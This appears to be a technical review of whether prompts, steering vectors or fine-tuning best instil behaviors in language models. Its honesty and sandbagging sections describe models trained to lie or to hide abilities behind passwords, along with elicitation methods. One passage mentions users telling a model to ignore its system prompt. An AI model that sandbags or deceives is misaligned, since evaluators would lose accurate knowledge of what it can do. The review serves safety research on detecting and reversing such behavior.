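Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that prompting was the most effective method overall. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion for open-ended answers. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, and the new study used most of the same method but a different way of searching for the steering strength.

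The earlier study rescaled every vector to length 1, so the best steering strength depended on the size of the model's hidden states. For emotions, the best strength was between 3 and 9 on Llama 3.1 70B, between 20 and 40 on Qwen3-4B, and between 1,000 and 1,800 on Gemma3-4B. A search over a few small values would find almost no effect on Gemma, which a researcher could mistake for resistance.

Blas and colleagues instead used half the difference between the two averages:

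v = (mean on statements with the trait − mean on statements with its opposite) / 2

In every model, this vector at a strength of 1 covers the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the trait's average. The strength was then raised step by step until the text stopped being fluent. On open-ended questions about the Big Five, the best kind of vector beat a descriptive prompt in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%.

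This result shows that a poor search can make steering look weaker than it is. It is less convincing as evidence of which method works better. The classifiers that scored the answers learned from the same 1,000 statements that Blas and colleagues used to build the vectors, which could favor steering. Blas and colleagues also searched over layers and strengths for the vectors but compared them with only one established prompting method. In the earlier study, prompts with separate example statements distinguished high from low extraversion more clearly than descriptive prompts did.

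Combining the prompt with the vector worked better than either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. It improved on the prompt alone by 5.6% to 21.9%, so in most models neither method by itself had reached the limit of what the model could express.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors for the Big Five, and that the vectors' effects depended strongly on context. A trait may therefore seem to resist steering only because the prompt calls for a different personality. The paper suggests that fine-tuning is more reliable for now, but bases this on other teams' work.

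### Traits that models show by default

Zeng and colleagues applied persona vectors to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered clinicians, elementary-school teaching, agents that carry out tasks, and general style and personality. They aimed to sort traits into those a model shows without steering, those steering can bring out, and those steering cannot bring out.

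The baseline B is the trait's score without steering. The gain Δ is the increase in that score at the highest steering strength, averaged over all the layers tested. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100.

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores rising as the strength increases at one layer or more.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the procedure cannot produce a usable vector.

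| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 52 because they leave out one trait for which the standard procedure produced no vector.

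Very few traits were intractable, but many barely changed because the models already showed them. Both models naturally showed all nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or focused on goals, as well as empathy and trustworthiness as a clinician. Hyperbole increased the most in both models, by 42 and 45 points. Hallucination increased by 39 points in Qwen3-8B. Sycophancy, the most likely of the seven Llama 2 behaviors to resist every method, increased by 33 points in gpt-oss-20b.

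Training seems to explain much of this pattern. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable. The six natural clinician traits were all among those seven, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either model.

The labels mostly reflect where a trait starts. Apart from outright failures to produce examples, Zeng and colleagues could predict the label from the baseline alone for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. A natural trait is therefore mainly one that starts near its ceiling. The labels do not show whether a model's empathy resists a prompt or vector that pushes against it, because Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer away from traits.

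Qwen3-8B was steered towards the 19 general traits two at a time. In 40 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, both traits ended up well below the level each had reached alone. This never happened when at least one trait was natural, which suggests that the model's default traits are fairly stable when vectors for other traits are added.

The intractable label is the least reliable of the three. Δ is an average over layers, so a trait that gained 45 points at one of five layers and nothing at the other four would average 9 and be labeled intractable. The label also covers cases in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The cutoffs matter somewhat, since moving the threshold for Δ to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested.

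For the one trait without a vector, steering seems to have failed because prompting did, rather than because the model lacked a usable direction for the trait. The model refused to produce examples of the trait, so the standard procedure had no examples to average. Zeng and colleagues recovered a direction from a related fine-tuned model, and it had a substantial though uneven effect on the original model. However, they did not run a control with random vectors, and one trait is a small basis for a general claim.

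## Can fine-tuning instill behaviors that prompts and steering vectors cannot?

Fine-tuning can probably teach a model detailed new content that a steering vector cannot. For tendencies and abilities the model already has, fine-tuning's advantage is smaller than early comparisons suggested. Prompts and activation edits have both restored abilities that earlier training had hidden, and a vector from one version of a model has reversed some effects of later fine-tuning.

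When fine-tuning works, it may have strengthened a tendency the model already had, such as honesty. It may have unlocked an ability the model had but didn't show. Or it may have taught the model something it lacked, such as a fact missing from its earlier training. The table shows what we would expect from prompts and steering vectors in each case.

| What training does | Prompt | Steering vector |
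|---|---|---|
| Strengthens a tendency | Should work, unless earlier training opposes the instruction | Should work, because the model already represents the tendency |
| Unlocks a hidden ability | Should work if some wording gets past whatever hides the ability | Should work if one direction separates hiding the ability from showing it |
| Teaches new content | Should work only if the prompt contains the content | Should mostly fail, because the same push at every token can't supply a detailed fact only where it belongs |

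### Tendencies present since pretraining

A language model first learns from trillions of tokens of general text (pretraining), then goes through shorter training stages that make it an assistant (post-training). If post-training mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies the model learned in pretraining, traits that are easy to train should also be easy to prompt and steer, because all three methods would act on the same tendencies.

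*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) built persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at points throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although the directions changed considerably during training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

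Post-training weakened some of these vectors but did not eliminate their effect. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector, while the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimization. Steering became harder here because the model was trained against the trait, so prompts that ask for evil or sycophantic answers would probably become less effective at the same stage.

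Some of the difficulty also seems to come from the trait itself. The evil vector reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, but humor had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humor requires language skills the model was still acquiring, which should make humor harder to instill with any method.

However, prompting and steering did not improve together. As pretraining went on, prompts generally produced the traits more often, but vectors from stages where prompts rarely worked could steer as strongly as later ones. This may be because the team built each vector only from answers that showed the trait, so even a prompt that usually failed could supply enough examples. The comparison is between stages of training rather than behaviors, but it shows that a model can respond unreliably to prompts for a trait and still be steered toward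 it.

None of this establishes that fine-tuning a model towards a trait moves it along that trait's persona vector. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper, interprets persona vectors as the explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model malicious in general. A more direct test, included in work on honesty, is to fine-tune a model into a bad tendency and see whether a vector extracted before the fine-tuning can reverse it.

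### Honesty

Honesty is a good example of a tendency because a dishonest model is often able to answer truthfully. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, instructs models to lie about facts they can state correctly, which distinguishes lying from ignorance.

Earlier evaluations, including AxBench, favored prompting and fine-tuning over steering. In another, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, steering increased honesty only weakly and fine-tuning did better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues disagree that steering is weak in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They built a vector for Llama-3.3-70B from the model's own honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios, then tested all 80 layers and found that the best was around layer 26.

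Steering with this vector raised honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%, cutting the dishonest share by about 60%. Wang and colleagues had reported a cut of about 15% from steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute most of the difference to better examples and a better layer. This is plausible, but the studies may also differ in other ways.

They compared three ways of applying the vector:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, and reached 77.1% on MASK.
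- Target steering changes a token only if its hidden state is on the dishonest side of a boundary, and moves it to a fixed point on the honest side. This produced the 81.2%.
- Mirror steering uses the same boundary but moves each token in proportion to its distance from it, and reached 75.5%.

Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on steering selectively, but the side effects do. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, and a win rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. At the strengths used in the main honesty experiment, uniform and target steering won only about 9% of comparisons, while mirror steering won about 42%. For a developer who needs a usable model, 75.5% is therefore a fairer estimate of what steering achieved than 81.2%.

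Honesty clearly doesn't resist steering on this model, but the MASK figures include no honest prompt or honesty training for comparison. Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios allow an indirect comparison. With a system prompt telling it to cover up a mistake, the model scored about 23 out of 100 for honesty. Steering raised the score to between 62 and 77, while replacing the instruction to deceive with an instruction to be truthful raised it to about 93. This favors prompting, but the comparison is uneven because the steered model still had the instruction to deceive.

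The same vector also increased honesty when the dishonesty came from fine-tuning. A copy of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice became broadly misaligned, and its MASK score fell to 46.2%. Target steering with the vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4%. The share of misaligned answers changed less, falling from 40.7% to 24.2%. So a direction from the original model could reverse the dishonesty caused by fine-tuning, but some of the other misalignment remained.

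In a separate test, Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors have to lie to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Some of the gain from target steering may have come from the impostors playing badly rather than being honest, given how much target steering damaged ordinary answers.

### Abilities that training has hidden

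Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). They then tried to restore the ability without the password.

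Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually worked. On programming and mathematics problems, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU's multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, a few demonstrations recovered much of the ability, but even many left the model well below its performance with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

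Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and unlocking often carried over even between areas with different passwords. This is hard to explain as ordinary teaching, because a few algebra solutions don't show how to solve problems in the other areas.

Ordinary prompts failed on these models because the locking procedure trained the models to answer badly without the password. Other prompts might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing prompts because they made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

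In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Prompts did not reliably restore the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so a gain from fine-tuning alone does not show whether a model was hiding an ability or learned it during the training.

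Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* that prompting is sometimes better. They tested password-locked versions of Mistral, an open model, and versions with an additional defense called circuit breaking, which trains the hidden states to differ when the password is absent. One prompt included five correctly answered questions. They also tried prefilling, in which they wrote the beginning of the model's answer to commit it to answering correctly. The table shows accuracy in percent.

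| Model | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

Both prompting methods beat fine-tuning on both password-locked models, which seems to reverse the 2024 result. Too little training data may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they did the same here, that was probably too few, since multiple-choice questions had needed hundreds in 2024. The instruction-tuned circuit-broken model comes closest to resisting every method in the table, with scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

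Models also differ in whether prompting or fine-tuning recovers more of a hidden ability when a prompt, rather than training, causes the sandbagging. Qwen3-32B scored 27% on MMLU when told to answer badly. Five correct examples in the prompt raised this to 73%, while LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 57%. On the same test, Llama-3.3-70B started at 16.5%, and examples raised its score only to 20%, while LoRA raised it to 74%.

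### Can steering unlock a hidden ability?

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added steering to the comparison, and steering failed. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the benchmark's results were as follows:

| Task | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Worked | Failed | Worked |
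| Writing code | Failed | Failed | Worked |

Le and colleagues got the opposite result for steering on multiple choice by applying the vector differently. They computed a difference-in-means direction between honest and sandbagging answers, then set each hidden state's position along that direction to the average position in honest answers, rather than adding a fixed amount of the vector. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a locked Gemma-2-9B.

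They attribute the earlier failure to a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position along the direction was −28 in the locked state and 68 in the unlocked state. Accuracy stayed low until the position moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common way of removing a direction, covered only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy.

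The threshold explains why a weak push does nothing, but it doesn't fully explain why adding a vector fails. Adding the difference-in-means vector once at full strength would also move the average locked state from −28 to 68. *The Elicitation Game* may have used an unsuitable strength or layer, or a vector built from poorer examples.

Results for code are more limited. Le and colleagues restored hidden programming ability in three models specialized for code, but in a general model, recovery was fragile and the text became less fluent. They used their own locked models, which were probably easier to unlock than the benchmark's. Their method also failed on circuit-broken models because later layers undid the change. Circuit breaking therefore seems to stop fixed edits to activations more reliably than it stops prefilling or fine-tuning, at least compared with Niyigaba and colleagues' results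 for the base version of Mistral.

Building such a direction requires honest answers from the model, which an outside evaluator without the password may not have. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removes this requirement by using 40 questions with known answers to calculate a single shift that, when added to the hidden states of all 40, moves the model towards the correct answers. On six locked models, this direction raised average accuracy on new school-science questions from 0.05 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for LoRA and 0.92 for the same models when answering honestly. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction computed from honest answers, and it unlocked two models that the honest-answer direction failed to unlock.

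This is better evidence of a hidden ability than a gain from fine-tuning would be. A single direction at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, compared with about 10 million in the LoRA correction. It contains no answers to the new questions, so those answers must have come from the model itself. The same three researchers wrote both papers, though, so an independent replication would be valuable.

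How a model came to hide its ability also affects which vector works. Le and colleagues found that a vector derived from school-science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so the subject made little difference. But vectors that restored ability in models prompted to underperform did not work on password-locked models, which had been trained to underperform, even though the outward behavior was the same.

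### Teaching something new

Fine-tuning should have its clearest advantage when the model lacks the knowledge or ability a behavior requires. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish prompts that reveal an ability from prompts that supply one. In their example, asking a model to act as a professional translator can reveal that it knows French, while including a French–English dictionary in the prompt gives it the ability to translate. A prompt can therefore supply what the model lacks, but someone has to include it each time.

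Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that a bridge that opened in 1962 opened in 1987. A prompt can state the false date. A steering vector built from answers that mention 1987 might make the model more likely to write "1987", but it would do the same for questions about other bridges. Fine-tuning can tie the date to this bridge, because the changed weights can have different effects on different questions. A trained intervention that depends on the hidden state might also do this, but it would be much more like fine-tuning than a fixed vector is.

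Implausible facts would help show whether a belief is hard to instill because of its content or because of the method used. If a model accepts a false opening date after training but still rejects the claim that gravity pushes objects upward, and prompts and edits to the model's internals also fail more often on the gravity claim, the difficulty comes from the content. The test would have to ask something like what happens to a ball when someone lets go of it, because a model can repeat a claim from its prompt or training while reasoning as if it were false.

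Fine-tuning also has limits, because it depends on the quality of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed well below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of providing demonstrations, worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it produced too few correct solutions to reward. Teaching a model a new ability under these conditions would probably be even harder than restoring one it already has.

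### Why training can seem to work when it hasn't

A model can do perfectly on the kind of example it was trained on without acquiring the intended behavior, because several different changes to the model can make the training answers more probable. For example, a model trained to pick the letter of the sycophantic answer could become more sycophantic, or it could learn what those answers tend to look like in multiple-choice questions. Testing it on more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which had happened. This may be why the refusal training on Llama 2 and the personality training on yes-or-no statements had so little effect in free text.

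Unlocking seems to carry over better, perhaps because the model only has to stop suppressing something it can already do. Success in one format still needs to be checked in another. Le and colleagues first scored their locked models by which answer letter was most probable. They recovered the same accuracy when they let the models write their answers freely.

A single training run can mislead in the same way. Niyigaba and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B five times, using four demonstrations each time. Accuracy on a science test averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Four runs at 91% and one at 19% would give almost exactly these figures. In that case, a researcher who did only the 19% run would have concluded that the behavior resists fine-tuning.

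## Does the difficulty lie in the behavior or in how the vector is built?

For the simplest steering vectors, the difficulty lies partly in the behavior and partly in how the vector is built. Datasets that are hard to steer with difference-in-means vectors tend to be hard in several models, and they stay hard when researchers change the prompts that supply the activations. But trained vectors and interventions whose strength varies from token to token succeed on many behaviors that difference-in-means vectors fail on, so a behavior that resists difference-in-means vectors isn't necessarily hard to control in general.

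Most of this evidence compares forms of steering with each other or with prompting. None of the studies publishes behavior-by-behavior scores for steering, prompting and fine-tuning together, so they offer little evidence about fine-tuning.

### The same datasets are hard in different models

The best evidence that the difficulty lies in the behavior comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets covering political views, religions, moral theories, personality traits, and several of the behaviors from the Llama 2 study. They used 40% of each dataset for building the vector, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing.

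They measured success with logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that matches the behavior and subtracted the logit of the answer that doesn't. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the averages. The slope is the dataset's steerability. If the average difference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2.

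Unlike a probability, a logit difference has no upper limit. If A and B are the only plausible answers, raising the difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the matching answer from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98, but both changes count equally toward the slope. A dataset therefore doesn't look resistant just because the model already favors the matching answer. But a vector can have a sizable slope without changing many of the model's answers.

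Steerability in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had a rank correlation of 0.77 across 40 datasets, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.87. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma, which covered only six behaviors. Tan and colleagues also report high correlations between every pair of four models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 70B.

Poor settings don't seem to explain why some datasets were hard to steer. When Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer on the worst datasets, they found the same layer for almost all of them. Widening or narrowing the range of steering strengths didn't change the overall pattern.

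They also tested the vectors with added instructions, such as telling the model that humans are or aren't watching it. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions were mostly easy to steer with them (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Agreement between the two models was weaker with the added instructions, at 0.59.

However, a dataset's average can hide a lot of variation between questions. In many of the hard datasets, the vector moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. A slope near zero may therefore mean that the vector does nothing, or that it has opposite effects on two groups of questions.

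### Changing the prompts behind the vector

The hard datasets may just need better prompts for collecting activations. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection.

Their prompts varied in three ways: whether they already contained the matching or non-matching answer, whether they included an instruction for or against the behavior, and whether they included five worked examples. That makes eight combinations, but a prompt with none of the three gives no contrast between positive and negative activations, which leaves seven. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested all seven on the same 500 plain questions.

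On average, all seven types of prompt moved the model towards the behavior, and none was clearly best. Datasets that were easy with one type also tended to be easy with the others. On about a third of the test questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the problem. Vectors built from the same type of prompt varied widely with only 5 to 30 examples, but with 200 or more, repeated samples gave almost the same vector, with cosine similarities above 0.99. So even on the hard datasets, Braun and colleagues had an accurate estimate of the average difference between positive and negative activations, yet adding that average didn't steer the model reliably.

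The seven types of prompt produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. If nearly perpendicular vectors can steer a behavior about equally well, the model probably doesn't have a single direction for that behavior that every method recovers. There may also be better directions that none of the seven types produced.

### Directional agreement

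Braun and colleagues found a property of the activations that predicts which datasets are hard. Each training question gives one difference, d, between the activation with the matching answer and the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and v:

agreement = average of (d·v) / (|d| × |v|)

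Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and there are three training questions for each of two behaviors.

| | Differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.89, 0.89, 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Behavior B | (5, 4), (4, −6), (−3, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.78, 0.55, −0.83 | 0.17 |

Both behaviors have the same steering vector, (2, 0), but it fits the examples of behavior A much better. For the third question of behavior B, the matching answer lies in roughly the opposite direction, so adding the vector would probably make that answer less likely.

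In the actual datasets, those with higher agreement among the individual differences had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way. Agreement was high in the six most steerable datasets, while in the six least steerable the differences were widely scattered and some were perpendicular to the vector.

Steering also worked better on datasets where the positive and negative activations separated cleanly along the steering vector than on those where they overlapped. The usual measure of this separation, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose both groups are normally distributed and their averages are 2 apart. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4, and a threshold halfway between the averages would classify about 98% of examples correctly. If the standard deviation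 is 2, d′ is 1, and the threshold would classify only about 69% correctly.

Outside these datasets, though, good separation doesn't guarantee good steering. In AxBench, DiffMean was the best method on average for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering models toward them.

### A dataset is not a behavior

These results show that difficulty stays with the dataset when the model or the prompts change. The problem may still be the dataset rather than the behavior it is supposed to represent. Tan and colleagues gave every model the same questions, so badly written questions would make a behavior look hard to steer in all of them. They mention poor data as one possible reason why some behaviors did not respond to steering. Another is that a dataset may mix several behaviors that the model treats separately.

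The format of the answers clearly contributed. In many datasets, steering worked better when the answer matching the behavior was "Yes" rather than "No", or when it was one option letter rather than the other. The better letter varied by dataset. It was B for accepting a neutral change of goals and A for one of the self-awareness vectors. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and the yes-or-no answers in the training data, so balancing isn't enough to remove these effects. In some datasets these two factors explained much of the variation between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

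It would help to test steering on a second, independently written set of questions about the same behavior. If the model's answers were equally hard to steer, that would be better evidence that the difficulty lies in the behavior than testing another model on the original questions would provide.

Low directional agreement is also ambiguous, because it shows only that one average describes the examples poorly. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable because a constant vector is too simple to approximate models' often nonlinear representations of many behaviors. If he is right, a more flexible intervention should succeed where the average difference fails.

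### What training adds to a constant vector

A steering vector can be trained instead of computed as an average. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which trains a constant vector while the model's weights stay frozen.

For each concept, RePS uses 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer o and an answer s that contains the concept. Another language model writes the answers with the concept. Training has two parts:

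1. It adds the vector at a randomly chosen strength and makes s more probable relative to o.
2. It removes the vector's direction from the hidden states and makes o more probable relative to s.

In the first part, training tries to increase

D₁ = (β / length of s) × log p(s) − (1 / length of o) × log p(o)

Here p is the probability that the steered model gives to an answer. Dividing by length prevents long answers from counting more because they have more tokens. The weight β is the larger of 1 and log p₀(o) − log p₀(s), where p₀ is the probability without steering. If the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −60 and the answer with the concept −100, β is 40. Answers that the unsteered model would almost never write therefore get extra weight.

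In the second part, o and s swap roles to give D₂, and each hidden state h becomes

h − (max(0, h·v) / |v|²) × v

If v is (2, 0) and h is (3, 4), then h·v is 6 and |v|² is 4, so the new state is (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). A state of (−3, 4) already points away from the concept and stays as it is. Training minimizes −log σ(D₁) − log σ(D₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

An earlier method, BiPO, also trains on preferences, but it measures them relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to its usual behavior. They also trained vectors the ordinary way, by making each successive word of s more probable. The table shows average combined scores on AxBench concepts.

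| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Vector trained on next words | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| RePS vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The Gemma-3 models had fewer concepts and could write longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models.

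On the two Gemma-2 models, ordinary next-word training accounts for about 85% of the improvement from DiffMean to RePS, and the preference objective adds a little more. On the Gemma-3 models, RePS leads by only 0.01 and 0.04, and Wu and colleagues found that the best scores of repeat runs could differ by up to 0.05. Training a vector is not enough to beat DiffMean, since BiPO did slightly worse despite the same amount of tuning as the other trained vectors.

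These results, like those for the trained vectors from Gröger and colleagues, suggest that DiffMean's low scores in AxBench are mostly due to how DiffMean builds its vectors. More flexible changes to the model didn't necessarily help. LoRA with the RePS objective scored 0.63 on Gemma-2-9B, below the constant vector's 0.76, although Wu and colleagues say a longer search for good settings might raise LoRA's score. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether LoRA and the vector failed on the same concepts.

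The ranking of prompting and steering can also reverse when the aim is to suppress a behavior. Wu and colleagues tested 20 rules that a program could check, with users who told the model to ignore its system prompt. A system prompt against the behavior scored 0.43 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.28 on Gemma-3-27B, and adding the system prompt after the user's message lowered the scores further. Steering with RePS vectors scored 0.87 and 0.73 on the same models. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did. How hard a behavior is to suppress therefore depends on the method and on what the user does.

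### Imitating a prompt token by token

The method from Heyman and Vandeputte goes beyond a constant vector, because a factor λ(h) adjusts the strength at each token. To train it, they proceed as follows:

1. They generate answers under prompts that ask for a trait, and keep only coherent answers that show the trait.
2. They run the model over each answer twice, once with the steering prompt and once without it. The difference between the hidden states at each token is the effect of the prompt at that token.
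3. They train the vector and the factor to reproduce the prompted hidden states, at the steered layer and all later ones, by minimizing the average squared error.

During training, a judge's rating of the trait sets the overall strength, so λ(h) only has to learn where to steer. An extra penalty keeps λ(h) from being zero at every token.

They tested the method on three traits from the original work on persona vectors, which were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To compare methods fairly, they adjusted the strength until the answers were equally coherent. Each cell of the table gives the average trait rating (0–100), first at a coherence of 80 out of 100 and then at the coherence of prompted answers, which is a stricter standard. All three steering methods act at one layer and only on the answer's tokens.

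| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector | 78.1 / 55.2 | 87.9 / 51.1 | 73.5 / 50.5 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token | 91.8 / 71.2 | 99.1 / 76.5 | 87.2 / 61.5 |
| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a trained constant vector achieves 77% of the increase from 49.8 to 99.1, so most of that increase doesn't require varying the strength by token. At the stricter standard, training the constant vector adds 21 points and varying the strength adds another 25. On Qwen at a coherence of 80, training the constant vector didn't help.

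Steering at every layer closed the remaining gap with prompting. When steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, constant vectors at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.3, and vectors of varying strength scored 96.4, slightly above prompting. For these traits, much of steering's weakness comes from using a single layer.

Heyman and Vandeputte give the results for individual traits only as charts, but the average limits how low any one trait's rating can be. At a coherence of 80 on Llama-3.1-8B, the three ratings average 99.1. None can exceed 100, so the lowest must be at least 97.3, and none of the three traits remains hard. With the other averages, one trait could be rated much lower. If the other two were at 100, it could be as low as 29.5 with the average of 76.5, or 61.6 with the average of 87.2 on Qwen.

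Some formats did remain hard. Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the format tests that Stolfo and colleagues had used, with these average success rates across four models:

- 10% without steering;
- 14% with a constant vector at one layer, trained to make successful answers more probable;
- 30% with Stolfo and colleagues' own method;
- 62% with a vector of varying strength at one layer, trained in the same way as the constant one;
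- 72% with the instruction in the prompt.

Here, unlike with the persona traits, varying the strength by token accounts for almost all of the improvement. This fits the earlier suggestion that steering at a constant strength suits general tendencies better than rules about particular places in the text. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the constant vector, because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1 in this test.

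For several types of instruction, training a vector to match the hidden states that the prompt produces barely reduced the error, so no single direction seems to capture what the prompt does. Five types also depend on a detail that varies from request to request, such as the number of sections, which a prompt can state but a single vector for the whole type can't specify.

Like persona vectors, this method is limited to behaviors that some prompt can produce. RePS is less limited in this way because its example answers come from another model.

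### Dividing the variation between behavior and method

If a better method raised every score but left the same behaviors hardest, the difficulty would still lie partly in the behavior. SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, allows a rough check because it includes both DiffMean and RePS. Across its nine combinations of domain and level on Gemma-2-9B, the gains from the two vectors correlate at only 0.18. Across the six combinations where the target isn't an exact word or format, the correlation is 0.83, though it is somewhat inflated because both gains are measured from the same unsteered scores. Similar cases are hard for both vectors, except when the target is an exact word or format, where only RePS has much effect.

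Prompting and DiffMean can also show how to divide the variation in scores into three parts. The first is how hard each level is on average, the second is how strong each method is on average, and the third is the interaction between them. The combined scores and their averages are:

| | Prompt | DiffMean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | 2.96 | 3.00 | 2.980 |
| Manner | 3.21 | 2.85 | 3.030 |
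| Exact feature | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.605 |
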